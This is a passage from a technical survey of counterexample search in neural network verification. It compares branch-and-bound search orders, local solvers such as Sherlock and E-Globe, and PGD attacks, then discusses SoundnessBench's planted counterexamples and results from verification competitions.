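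ABONN likewise gained on unsafe instances and matched the baseline on the safe ones for the smaller MNIST network. But on the Deep network, it was also faster on safe instances. This is odd, because every search order produces the same tree on a safe instance if each split depends only on the subproblem. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that their search order led the splitting rule to better choices, but leave the explanation to future work.

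A later experiment by Ren and colleagues shows that Oliva's order is good for finding counterexamples. On 500 problems, again with similar networks, Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7. But Oliva proved only 284 problems safe and α,β-CROWN proved 364, so α,β-CROWN solved more in total. In the original Oliva experiments, α,β-CROWN had solved far fewer than Oliva. Neither comparison is a fair test of α,β-CROWN's speed, much of which comes from using a graphics processor. The papers describe machines with eight processor cores and don't mention a graphics processor.

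It is also unclear how hard these counterexamples were to find. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues chose the box size for each image so that the baseline had to split at least once. This excludes instances where the first relaxation solution is already a counterexample, but not those that a gradient attack would solve immediately. VeriNet's results suggest that a few gradient steps might have found some of the counterexamples that took Oliva minutes. Unlike the BaB-Attack experiments, the ABONN and Oliva experiments did not run PGD on the unsafe instances first.

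### Low bounds and loose relaxations

All three methods assume that a subproblem with a low bound is more likely to contain a counterexample. But the bound combines two quantities. If m is the true minimum of f in the subproblem and e is the relaxation error, then

ℓ = m − e.

A subproblem with a bound of −5 could have m = −4 and e = 1, or m = 1 and e = 6. It contains a counterexample only in the first case.

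A small network shows how misleading the bound can be. Let x range from −2 to 2 and let

f(x) = 1 + 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x),

with two separate ReLUs that receive the same input. They always cancel, so f is 1 everywhere. The triangle relaxation treats them separately. At x = 0 it allows the first to output 0 and the second to output 1, which gives a lower bound of −9. A search guided by the bound would prefer this subproblem to one with a bound of −2 and a real counterexample. In this case a single split removes the error, because fixing one ReLU also determines the other. In a large network the error may come from many ReLUs, and a search could split dozens of times before the bound rises. Li and colleagues observe that a few places where the relaxation is especially loose often hold the bound down.

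The experiments provide only weak evidence that subproblems with low bounds are more likely to contain counterexamples. In BaB-Attack, using the bounds to guide the search doubled the number of successes on network A from 8 to 16, but on network B the number rose only from 4 to 6. Even the gain on A may not come from favoring low bounds. The guided search also discards subproblems with positive bounds, which the random search apparently did not do, and with T = 0.1 it favored low bounds only mildly among the remaining subproblems.

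Zhang, Bandara and colleagues varied the weight λ in Oliva's score on 25 problems from the Wide network. With λ = 0 the greedy search always takes the subproblem with the lowest bound, and with λ = 1 it takes the deepest open subproblem regardless of its bound. The mean speed-up over the baseline was between 3.4 and 4.7 for every λ tested, and was highest at λ = 0.5. Since the speed-up was at least 3.4 even when the search ignored the bounds, most of the gain on these problems seems to come from going deep early instead of finishing each level first, and less from the choice of branch.

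A more direct test would take unsafe instances with known counterexamples and record how the subproblems that contain them rank by lower bound. None of the three papers reports this. The score also leaves out the value of f(x̄). ABONN and Oliva run the network on x̄, but when f(x̄) is positive, they record only that the candidate is spurious. A subproblem with ℓ = −2 and f(x̄) = 0.1 may be more promising than one with ℓ = −5 and f(x̄) = 4, because its candidate almost violates the property in the real network. BaB-Attack does use values of f. It keeps a pool of the inputs where f is lowest, and the large neighbourhood search built on that pool produced most of its successes on network B.

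## Local solvers that keep the ReLUs exact: Sherlock, the relaxing walk and E-Globe

A local solver starts from one input and looks for a better input nearby, in the same activation pattern or a neighbouring one, whereas BaB-Attack, ABONN and Oliva search the whole tree of patterns. Unlike a relaxation, a local solver keeps every ReLU exact, so it cannot return a spurious solution, apart from numerical tolerances. Like PGD, it can still stop at a local minimum.

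### The best input within one pattern

Run the network on an input x and note which ReLUs are on. For every input x′ with the same pattern,

f(x′) = g·x′ + t,

where g is the gradient of f at x and t is a constant. The input to each ReLU is also a linear function of x′, so one inequality per ReLU is enough to keep the pattern fixed: the ReLU's input must be at least 0 if it is on and at most 0 if it is off. Minimising f under these inequalities and the input ranges is a linear program. Since x itself satisfies all of them, the result is never worse than f(x).

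PGD follows the same gradient, but the user has to guess the step size. The linear program finds the best point in the region where the gradient is valid. In the running example on [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], with f = 3 − |x₁ + x₂|, PGD needed two steps of 0.5 to get from (0.5, 0.1) to the corner (1, 1). One linear program gets there directly, but f is 1 at that corner, and no input with the same pattern has a lower value. The counterexamples near (−2, −2) have the opposite pattern.

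A search therefore has to try several patterns. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, chose them by drawing random points around the best inputs found so far. They looked for the smallest change that alters an image's label. Because they measured the change by its Euclidean length, the problem within each pattern is a quadratic program, whereas for a box it would be a linear program.

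Croce and Hein compared the attack with an exact solver on 50 MNIST images and two small networks, with 50 and 65 ReLUs. The attack checked at most 1,531 patterns per image and matched the exact optimum every time. The changes found by the Carlini and Wagner attack were 3% and 7% larger on average, with a maximum of 45%. Larger networks have far more patterns, and there the attack sometimes did worse than Carlini and Wagner's. On 79 images where it did worse, Croce and Hein ran it six more times, each time from its previous result, and it then beat Carlini and Wagner's attack on 24.

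### Sherlock: local steps and a mixed-integer check

Sherlock solves linear programs within individual patterns and runs a check that covers all patterns. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* to find a network's smallest and largest outputs to within a tolerance δ. It finds the minimum as follows.

1. Choose an allowed input.
2. Solve the linear program for its pattern, move to the solution and repeat until f stops falling. Let u be the final value.
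3. Ask a mixed-integer solver for any allowed input with f ≤ u − δ.
4. If there is one, return to step 2 from that input.
5. If there is none, stop. The true minimum lies between u − δ and u.

Every return to step 2 lowers u by at least δ, so the loop must end. In the running example with δ = 0.1, a start at (0.5, 0.1) leads to (1, 1), where f = 1. The solver then looks for an input with f ≤ 0.9 and might return (−1.1, −1). The linear program for the new pattern moves to (−2, −2), where f = −1. A second check finds no input with f ≤ −1.1, so Sherlock stops. Without the linear programs, each check might have lowered f by only 0.1, and the search could have taken more than thirty checks.

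The local steps reduce the number of checks but don't make the last one easier. That check has to prove that no better input exists in any pattern, which is as hard as the original verification problem. If the user only needs to know whether the property holds, the loop is unnecessary, because one check for f < 0 is enough when the first local search fails.

Step 2 can stop too early, because the solution of a linear program usually lies on the boundary of its pattern, where some ReLU has input 0. Sherlock counts such a ReLU as on. Take one input x between −3 and 3 and let

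f(x) = 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which is simply x + 2. From x = 1, the first linear program stops at x = 0. Both ReLUs now count as on, and x = 0 is the only input with that pattern, so the local search ends at f = 2 although f keeps falling to −1 at x = −3. (On a computer, rounding error may push the point to one side or the other.) The mixed-integer check repairs the mistake, but it takes much longer than a linear program.

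Dutta and colleagues applied Sherlock to networks with up to 1,500 neurons. On random networks, where fewer ReLUs may be stable, they report consistent results only up to 250 neurons with sparse connections and 100 with dense ones.

### Crossing into the next pattern

Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, handle the boundary with a small mixed-integer program. They draw a random input and solve the linear program for its pattern. The mixed-integer program then frees only the ReLUs whose input is 0 at the solution and finds the best input in all the patterns that meet at that point. They repeat this until f no longer improves, which guarantees a local minimum, and then draw another input.

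They prove that the search converges to the global optimum, because there are finitely many patterns and random samples eventually reach every one that has positive volume. The search could take far too long if the right pattern fills a tiny part of the box. The mixed-integer programs also grow with the number of ReLUs at 0.

The relaxing walk avoids mixed-integer programs altogether. It comes from Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*.

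1. Solve the linear program for the pattern of the current input x⁰, and call the solution x¹.
2. If f(x¹) is no lower than f(x⁰), stop.
3. Otherwise continue a little further in the same direction, to x¹ + 0.01·(x¹ − x⁰). If this takes an input out of its range, leave that input at its value in x¹.
4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

In the one-input example, the walk goes from 1 to 0, steps to −0.01, and the next linear program takes it to −3. Tong and colleagues expect the extra step to lower f because gradients usually change little between neighbouring patterns, but it doesn't always do so. A longer step could skip a small region, and a shorter one might not leave the old region in floating-point arithmetic.

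The first walk starts from a relaxation solution. The mixed-integer encoding has a variable b for each ReLU, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and requires

v ≤ u·b and v ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

In the relaxation, b can take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating b from these two inequalities gives v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. So the walk starts from the same kind of input that BaBSR tests, then searches for a better one.

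To get more starting points, Tong and colleagues add constraints to the relaxation one at a time. Each constraint forces one ReLU into the opposite of its state at the latest solution. They choose the ReLU at random, favouring those whose relaxed b differs most from their real state. If the relaxation still has a solution, another walk starts from that solution. Once they have tried every ReLU, they remove the constraints and begin again.

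Starting from the relaxation solution helps where the gradient is zero. In the earlier example f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − 0.9d), a walk from a typical random input stops immediately, but the relaxation solution is already the true minimum. It also helps on the box [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], where the relaxation leads directly to (−2, −2) and a walk from (0.5, 0.1) ends at the wrong corner, as PGD does.

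### The walk against a mixed-integer solver

Tong and colleagues first tested the walk on 90 networks with random weights, with one hour for each. They compared it with Gurobi on the full mixed-integer problem and with the method of Perakis and Tsiourvas. The walk's best value was at least 1% better than Gurobi's on 55.1% of the networks and at least 1% worse on 12.4%. Against the Perakis and Tsiourvas method, the figures were 64.4% and 12.2%.

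The walk outperformed Perakis and Tsiourvas's method mainly because it was faster on large networks. With 100 inputs and two layers of 500 ReLUs, the walk finished an average of 25.4 local searches in the hour, while their method finished one. On networks with ten inputs, the two methods found similarly good values.

The second test is closer to verification. For 50 MNIST images and a classifier with 1,000 ReLUs, both programs tried to make a likely wrong label outscore the correct one. The pixel changes could add up to at most 5, a different constraint from the usual box. The walk found an f at least 1% lower than Gurobi's on 68% of the images, and Gurobi did better on 30%. On five images, the walk found a counterexample and Gurobi did not.

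This shows that the walk is useful when an exact solver runs out of time. The experiment includes no gradient attack, so it doesn't show that linear programs are better than gradient steps. An hour is also very long for such a search. VeriNet found each of its MNIST counterexamples within a second, although on a different allowed set.

### Replacing the linear programs with gradient steps

A direct comparison came almost two years later in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Gradient Walk, replaces the linear program with a gradient step, which takes about as long as running the network a few times. When progress slows, the search adds random noise to the best input found so far and continues from there.

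A second version also adjusts the step size. It calculates how far the input can move along the gradient before a ReLU switches, and lengthens the step if it would cross too few activation patterns. In deep networks with small weights, gradients become very small, so ordinary steps hardly move the input.

Tong and colleagues tested both versions on 720 random networks with 10 to 1,000 inputs, two to eight hidden layers and 100 to 10,000 ReLUs per layer. Each method had two hours on one processor core. Both versions did better overall than the walk with linear programs and than plain projected gradient steps. The version with adjusted steps did best on the deeper networks and on those with 100 or 1,000 inputs. The walk with linear programs did best in the three settings with the smallest depth and width, and its results improved relative to the others as the time limit grew.

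The comparison with plain gradient steps is less informative for verification than it looks. As described, the plain method runs from a single random start, so it can spend most of the two hours at one local minimum. Its steps are also proportional to the gradient, whereas PGD on a box uses only the gradient's signs. PGD's steps therefore don't shrink when the gradient does, and it would gain less from the adjustment. The two-hour limit also excludes the time needed to tune the gradient methods on separate networks, with five minutes for each of 45 combinations of settings.

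### Writing a ReLU as two numbers whose product is zero

E-Globe, the verifier that Li and colleagues built to find f* to within ε, gets its upper bounds from a general nonlinear solver. The solver treats the inputs and all the neuron values as variables, so it needs the ReLUs in the form of equations. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output v, E-Globe introduces two numbers p and q and requires

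z = p − q, v = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0.

Because the product is zero, at least one of the two numbers is zero. If z is positive, q must be 0 and p = z. If z is negative, p must be 0 and q = −z. If z is 0, both are 0. In every case, v = max(z, 0). A condition that forces at least one of two non-negative numbers to be zero is called a complementarity constraint. Stable ReLUs don't need one because they are linear.

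Any point that satisfies these constraints gives an upper bound, even if the solver has not reached a minimum. Its neuron values are those the network computes from its input x, so the objective value is f(x). The same is true of a relaxation solution that satisfies every ReLU equation.

Other researchers have used the same equations in different ways. *(DNN)^2* (2026) starts from them to build relaxations, which give lower bounds. Liu and Dvorkin (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, drop the condition pq = 0 and instead add ρ times the sum of all the products to the objective. They rewrite each product as

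pq = (p + q)²/4 − (p − q)²/4,

replace the second square by a linear approximation at the current values, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat. With ρ = 0, only the two lower sides of the triangle would remain. If ρ is too small, the solution can still have positive products, and then it is spurious. Liu and Dvorkin calculate a minimum for ρ and find that 1.2 to 2 times this value works in their experiments on scheduling electricity use in data centres, but they cannot guarantee it.

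### The interior-point solve and warm starts

E-Globe solves its equations with IPOPT, an interior-point solver. A minimum satisfies first-order conditions called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Under one of them, every inequality has either zero slack or a zero multiplier, so the product of the two is zero. IPOPT first replaces that zero with a small positive number, then takes Newton steps towards a solution and reduces the number towards zero. The layer equations need to hold only at the end, so before then the solver can pass through values that the network could never produce. This lets it change activation patterns without crossing their boundaries one by one.

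*Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization* (2023) uses IPOPT as a faster substitute for a mixed-integer solver, but gives it the network as a single function of the inputs. IPOPT can then use only gradients, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. In E-Globe's form, the products pq have nonzero second derivatives that the solver can use.

When branch and bound splits on a ReLU, E-Globe starts the next solve from the previous solution and its multipliers. Fixing the ReLU on sets q = 0 and p = z; fixing it off sets p = 0 and z = −q. Only a few rows of the solver's equations change, so the new solve usually needs just a few Newton steps. On one representative case, this made the solves 2 to 5 times as fast over the first five rounds of splitting. The paper's introduction mentions a speed-up of up to ten times, which does not appear in this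 experiment.

A warm start can hinder the search for new inputs. In the part where the split ReLU keeps its old state, the old solution still satisfies all the constraints and is a local minimum, so the solver tends to stay there. A new upper bound is more likely to come from the other part.

### What the optimality result covers

Li and colleagues prove that the solver's result is the best input within its pattern under two conditions. No unstable ReLU can have p and q both at zero, which ensures that the solution belongs to exactly one pattern, and the constraints must satisfy a standard technical condition. The proof uses the fact that the problem within one pattern is a linear program, so every local minimum is global.

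The pattern in the theorem may not be the one that contains the global minimum. In the running example on [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], the corner (1, 1) satisfies both conditions. The first ReLU has p = 2 and q = 0, and the second has p = 0 and q = 2. The corner is the best input in its pattern, but its value is f = 1, while f* is −1. PGD stops at the same corner, and one linear program in the relaxing walk gives the same guarantee as the theorem. Guaranteeing a result within ε of f* therefore still depends on the lower bound from branch and bound.

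The first condition often seems to fail, but only for a few ReLUs. Over 100 CIFAR-10 cases, usually fewer than five ReLUs, and never more than ten, had both numbers near zero. If the best input in a pattern is unique, it is a vertex, where there are at least as many tight constraints as pixel values. With 3,072 pixel values and at most ten ReLUs at zero, at least 3,062 of the values must be at the ends of their ranges. The solver's solutions are thus almost corners of the box, which is where PGD's sign steps also lead.

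### When the product is only nearly zero

An interior-point method works poorly with pq = 0, because no point has p and q both positive and a product of zero. E-Globe therefore uses pq ≤ τ instead, with a tolerance τ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. The ReLU's output can then be too high by min(p, q), which is the same error that DeepSoI minimises. Since pq ≤ τ, this error is at most √τ, or 0.0032 for τ = 10⁻⁵. It is largest at z = 0.

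Li and colleagues report that the effect on the upper bound is below 10⁻⁵. This is plausible when most ReLUs are far from zero, because for a ReLU with |z| = 1 the error is at most about τ. But the worst case is larger. Take the network from the discussion of loose relaxations and change its constant to 0.02:

f(x) = 0.02 + 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x).

The two ReLUs cancel, so f is 0.02 everywhere and the instance is safe. With τ = 10⁻⁵, the solver can set x = 0, give the first ReLU an output of 0 and the second an output of 0.0032, and report a value of −0.012. Because the solver minimises f, it tends to use the tolerance wherever that lowers the reported value.

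The soundness proof applies only to exact solutions, so a verifier should run the network on the input the solver returns and use the resulting value. The published algorithm omits this step and reports an instance as unsafe as soon as the solver's value is negative. Running the CIFAR-10 network once would take about 850,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with a solve that can take 30 seconds. It would also make the upper bound valid for any solver tolerance, as long as the verifier first clips the input to the box.

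### E-Globe and PGD on 100 images

Li and colleagues compared E-Globe's upper bounds with PGD's on the first 100 CIFAR-10 cases, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. They computed f* with an exact solver. The relative gap is the distance between a bound and f*, divided by the absolute value of f*.

| | PGD, radius 0.03 | E-Globe, radius 0.03 | PGD, radius 0.01 | E-Globe, radius 0.01 |
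|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bounding rate | 42% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Mean gap to f* | 0.204 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.0005 |
| Mean relative gap | 5.781 | 0.008 | 0.32 | 0.0009 |

E-Globe's local minima were almost always close to the global one. On ten MNIST images with a radius of 0.1, the mean gap was larger, at 0.43, but still only 4% of f*. E-Globe took a mean of 1.4 seconds per solve on these images, compared with 161 seconds for the exact solver. However, the exact solver also proves that its answer is the global minimum, which E-Globe's upper-bound step does not do.

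For some of the hardest CIFAR-10 cases, f* may be uncertain because many runs of the exact solver reached the 2,500-second limit. A solver that stops at its time limit may have found the minimum but has not proved it, so its best value is only another upper bound.

The first row of the table, for PGD, is harder to interpret. The paper defines the rate as the share of cases with an optimal upper bound, which would mean that PGD reached the optimum in 42% and 21% of cases. But the paper explains PGD's low rate by saying that PGD gives no valid upper bound when it finds no counterexample. This is wrong, because a failed attack still ends at an allowed input, and the objective value there is a valid upper bound even if the program doesn't return it.

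The explanation also suggests that the rate may count the cases in which PGD found a counterexample. That would fit the higher rate at the larger radius, because larger boxes contain more counterexamples but should make the exact minimum harder to reach. In that case, 42% would be a poor measure of PGD's quality, because no search can find counterexamples on safe instances. The mean gaps might then cover fewer cases for PGD than for E-Globe.

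Another problem arises if the attack stopped at its first counterexample, as attacks often do. On an unsafe instance where it found f = −0.01 and f* is −0.5, it would not have tried to go lower, but the difference would still count as part of its gap.

### PGD with the same amount of time

PGD took an average of 0.002 seconds, and E-Globe took up to 30 seconds. Li and colleagues don't give the number of PGD steps or restarts, but 0.002 seconds allows a few dozen steps at most on this network. In 30 seconds, PGD could run about 15,000 times in sequence, and more on a graphics processor. The chance that all 15,000 runs miss the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ if one start in 1,000 leads to it, and about 98.5% if one in a million does.

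Published tests suggest that extra restarts would close part of the gap. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier kept 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD without restarts, only 0.2 points less than with fewer steps. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images.

An attack's results also depend on its implementation. *AttackBench* (2024) scores attacks by how close they come to the best known result. On one model, six versions of PGD or its close relative BIM scored between 76% and 86.6% with about 1,000 runs of the network each. APGD, which adapts its step size, reached 95.8% with the same number of runs. A noticeable gap between PGD and another method can therefore come from a weak version of PGD rather than from gradient search itself.

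*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of attacks with an exact solver. The smallest successful change that the attacks found had a strong linear relationship with the true minimum. Adding attacks to the pool improved the prediction of the true minimum, with diminishing returns.

Running PGD for longer would not find every counterexample. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an "eight" on which PGD failed with 200 steps and 10 restarts, while a mixed-integer solver found a change that turned it into a "two". In a large part of the box, PGD moved away from the counterexample. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), PGD from a single random start nearly always succeeds when the nearest counterexample is well inside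 the box, but its success rate drops sharply when that counterexample is close to the edge. BaB-Attack found 88 counterexamples that even 1,000 long runs per image missed.

A fair test would give PGD the same time as E-Globe, let it continue past the first counterexample and record the lowest f it reaches on all 100 cases. It should also include PGD followed by a single linear program within PGD's final pattern. If the linear program closed most of the gap to E-Globe, E-Globe's advantage would come from converging more precisely to minima that PGD already finds. If the gap remained, the interior-point solver would be finding better patterns.

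### When a lower positive bound is worth its cost

On a safe instance, lowering the upper bound from 0.2 to 0.003 doesn't help answer a yes/no question. If the goal is to find f* itself, the same improvement can determine whether the search ends. Suppose the upper bound is 0.2 above f* and the user wants the two bounds to be within 0.1 of each other. The lower bound can never exceed f*, so the gap stays at least 0.2, however much the search splits, until it finds a better input. With an upper bound 0.003 above f*, the search can stop once the lower bound is within 0.097 of f*.

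With a tolerance of 0.5, the search can stop with either upper bound, but the better one lets it stop when the lower bound is 0.497 below f* instead of 0.3 below. This may save a few splits or several thousand, depending on how quickly the lower bound is rising at that point.

A positive upper bound can also help indirectly. E-Globe adds a bonus to its splitting score for subproblems whose ReLU states match the pattern of the best input found, because the minimum is probably nearby. On one hard instance, this raised the lower bound faster than FSB, the rule it builds on, and the difference was clear after about 200 rounds. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the pattern of a PGD solution, which takes a fraction of the time to find, would have worked as well.

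E-Globe limits computation by solving for a new upper bound only occasionally. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the lower-bound computations have taken about as long as one solve. If the two run one after the other, about half the total time goes to upper bounds. For a yes/no question, it would take less computation to run a gradient attack first and call the interior-point solver only if both the attack and a first proof attempt fail.

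## Networks with planted counterexamples: SoundnessBench and the verification competitions

Li and colleagues could measure how far E-Globe's upper bounds were from f* because an exact solver had computed f* for most of their cases. On harder instances, f* is unknown. If every search fails, the instance may be safe or its counterexample may be hard to find, and BaB-Attack left 3,112 images in this state. If a verifier wrongly declares such an instance safe, nobody can produce the counterexample that would expose the error.

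*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, from the 2023 competition. No competitor found a counterexample in it. Marabou reported proofs that every instance was safe, but the organisers later found them unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks that have counterexamples at known inputs. A verifier that reports one of these instances as safe must contain a bug.

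### Training a network to hide a counterexample

SoundnessBench has 26 small networks with 10, 25 or 75 inputs. They include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and some use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 random points, randomly gave each point one of two labels, and placed a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around it. In ten of the boxes, they chose a random input to become a counterexample. In each case, every coordinate of the input is at least 98% of the way from the centre of the box to the edge, so the input is close to a corner. The other ten boxes have no planted input, so that developers cannot assume every instance is unsafe.

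With two labels, f is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one. The training loss has two parts. The first is the average over the planted inputs x′ of

max(0, f(x′) + 0.01).

This is zero once f(x′) is −0.01 or lower, so training has no reason to push f further down. An ordinary classification loss would keep pushing, which makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find. On four settings of one architecture, an average of 5.8 to 10 planted inputs out of ten stayed hidden with this loss, compared with 0 to 1.2 with the ordinary one. (The printed formula takes the correct label's score at the original point instead of at x′. This must be a slip, because a counterexample depends on both scores at the same input.)

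The second part trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else. In each round, PGD attacks all 20 boxes with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the loss rewards the correct label at the points PGD reaches. Training only on the latest points tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the points from the last 300 rounds. When they kept points from only the last one or ten rounds, no planted input stayed hidden.

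After 5,000 rounds, SoundnessBench attacked each planted instance with AutoAttack and with 1,000 PGD runs of 5,000 steps. It discarded any instance where either attack found a counterexample, leaving 206 of the original 260.

### A narrow dip in one dimension

The planted counterexamples occupy very small regions. For two networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated the distance from each planted input to the nearest correctly classified one. The mean was 0.00026 for one of them, a convolutional network with 25 inputs that can each vary over a range of 1. A cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed input volume. The real region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has no realistic chance of reaching it.

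A network with one input between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs shows why other methods might succeed:

f(x) = 1 − 1010·[ReLU(x − 0.98) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.981) + ReLU(x − 0.982)].

Here f is 1 almost everywhere, but between 0.98 and 0.982 it dips to a minimum of −0.01 at x = 0.981. PGD has a gradient to follow from only 0.2% of starting points, and even from these, a step longer than 0.002 leaves the dip. With a single input, enough restarts would still find the dip, but in ten dimensions, a dip this narrow in every direction would fill only 10⁻²⁷ of the box.

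The triangle relaxation finds the counterexample at once. It caps the first and third ReLUs at 0.02x and 0.018x, and the second adds nothing to the objective until x passes 0.981. The relaxed objective therefore falls steadily up to that point and rises steeply afterwards. Its minimum of about −36.7 is a very loose lower bound, but it occurs exactly at the counterexample. Bound propagation with a lower slope of 0 for the second ReLU proposes x = 1, where f = 1.

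In a large network, the relaxation's solution is unlikely to land on a counterexample this easily, because relaxation errors from many ReLUs can move it elsewhere. Still, the training directly hides counterexamples only from the attacks it uses, not from a linear program or an exact solver.

### False claims of safety

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the benchmark with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They tested two of the verifiers with two splitting methods each, and one in two versions. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of planted instances.

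| Verifier | Counterexamples found | False claims of safety |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 6 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 10 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | At least 3 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | At least 3 | 0 |

The false claims by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all came from an error in how auto_LiRPA, the library both used to compute bounds, handled average pooling. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The library computed bounds as if neighbouring windows never overlapped, and when they did, it gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's false claims were on vision transformers and on a network with a smooth activation function.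 Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it uses Gurobi, but the cause is unknown.

A verifier can also pass this test by running out of time. PyRAT made no false claims, but it found no counterexamples either and didn't support the vision transformers.

Another experiment shows how large an error can go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input box and the computed ranges of the neurons. The first false claim appeared only after the box and the ranges had both been shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. Shrinking the box by just over 2% is enough to exclude the planted input. Past that point, the verifiers avoided a false claim only because their bounds were too loose to complete the proof.

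They also made the verifiers discard new subproblems at random. This led to a false claim of safety only when the share discarded reached 38% to 45%. Each split creates two subproblems, so the list of subproblems keeps growing on average unless the verifier discards or proves safe about half of the new ones. A bug that loses one subproblem in ten could easily hide the counterexample, but the verifier would still run out of time before claiming safety.

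### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition used a new version of the benchmark, with 60 instances on two ReLU networks, one of them a residual network. The time limits averaged 150 seconds. Ladner and colleagues list the new version with about 12,000 inputs, far more than the original, but their table has errors. For example, it lists at most 308 inputs for an object-detection benchmark whose images have 8,112 values.

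| Verifier | Counterexamples | Proved safe | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 | 49 |

The last column includes timeouts, errors and answers of "unknown". The other six verifiers either did not enter or settled nothing.

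Some of the 60 instances are safe. Five verifiers each proved 14 safe, and these must be nearly the same 14, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the rest. Some of the five may share code for computing bounds, but CORA and PyRAT use a different method, based on zonotopes, so a common bug is unlikely to explain the agreement. At least 45 instances are unsafe, and probably 46.

A wrong answer is either a false claim of safety or a reported counterexample that failed the organisers' check, and the published totals combine the two. Each wrong answer subtracts 150 points, while a correct answer adds 10. α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples than vibecheck on this benchmark but finished behind it because of its one wrong answer.

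In the original tests, no verifier found nearly as many. The networks and time limits have changed since then, so the improvement may not be due to better search. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, and every team chooses its own settings, so the comparison isn't blind. But vibecheck, which comes from another university, found 39, so inside knowledge wasn't needed to find that many.

### Attack or complete search

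The competition records running times but not which stage of a verifier found each counterexample. SuperSimple's PGD found none of the planted inputs, as the benchmark's designers intended. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck found the most, and both combine branch and bound with mixed-integer solvers. This suggests that complete search found most of their counterexamples, although α,β-CROWN also has stronger attacks than plain PGD, including BaB-Attack.

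CORA also uses branch and bound, splitting on inputs and neurons. It proved all 14 safe instances but found no counterexamples, so branch and bound alone was not enough to find them. Success must also depend on which inputs a verifier tests during the search, or on its use of an exact solver.

n2v is harder to explain. It proved nothing safe, not even the 11 instances that SuperSimple proved by bound propagation alone, so its proof methods probably made little progress on these networks. That suggests its 14 counterexamples came from PGD, but SuperSimple's PGD found none. The two attacks may have used very different numbers of steps and restarts. None of these results shows how many planted inputs came from relaxation solutions.

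### Unsafe instances on the other benchmarks

In the main track, the verifiers found counterexamples for at least 1,184 of the 3,373 instances. More than half of these, 662, came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and 127 came from the image classifiers in the CORA benchmark. Four benchmarks, including the one for vision transformers, had no known counterexamples.

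Most counterexamples were easy to find. SuperSimple found 1,007 of them, or 85%, including all 662 in safeNLP, where it typically took about a tenth of a second. It recorded no results on eight benchmarks, so it may not have been able to run them. On the others it missed 82, and 45 of those were in SoundnessBench.

The collision-avoidance benchmark has 47 unsafe instances. All twelve verifiers other than Agate found 35 of them, each in under 9 seconds, and at least six verifiers found each of the remaining 12. (Agate had a bug that corrupted its counterexamples.)

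Outside SoundnessBench, few counterexamples were so hard to find that nearly every verifier missed them. The main exception was the traffic-sign benchmark, where plain PGD has no gradient to follow. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there, vibecheck 22, PyRAT one and the others none. In a benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers, one counterexample was found only by vibecheck, which took 4.2 seconds. In SoundnessBench, at least 11 counterexamples were found only by α,β-CROWN and vibecheck.

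The results also allow a rough comparison of gradient search with sampling, which NNV and SobolBox use.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Known unsafe | SuperSimple (PGD) | NNV | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 645 | 203 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | 12 | Not entered |
| Malware classifiers | About 4,000 | 29 | 29 | 17 | Not entered |
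| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 39 | 35 | 10 | Not entered |

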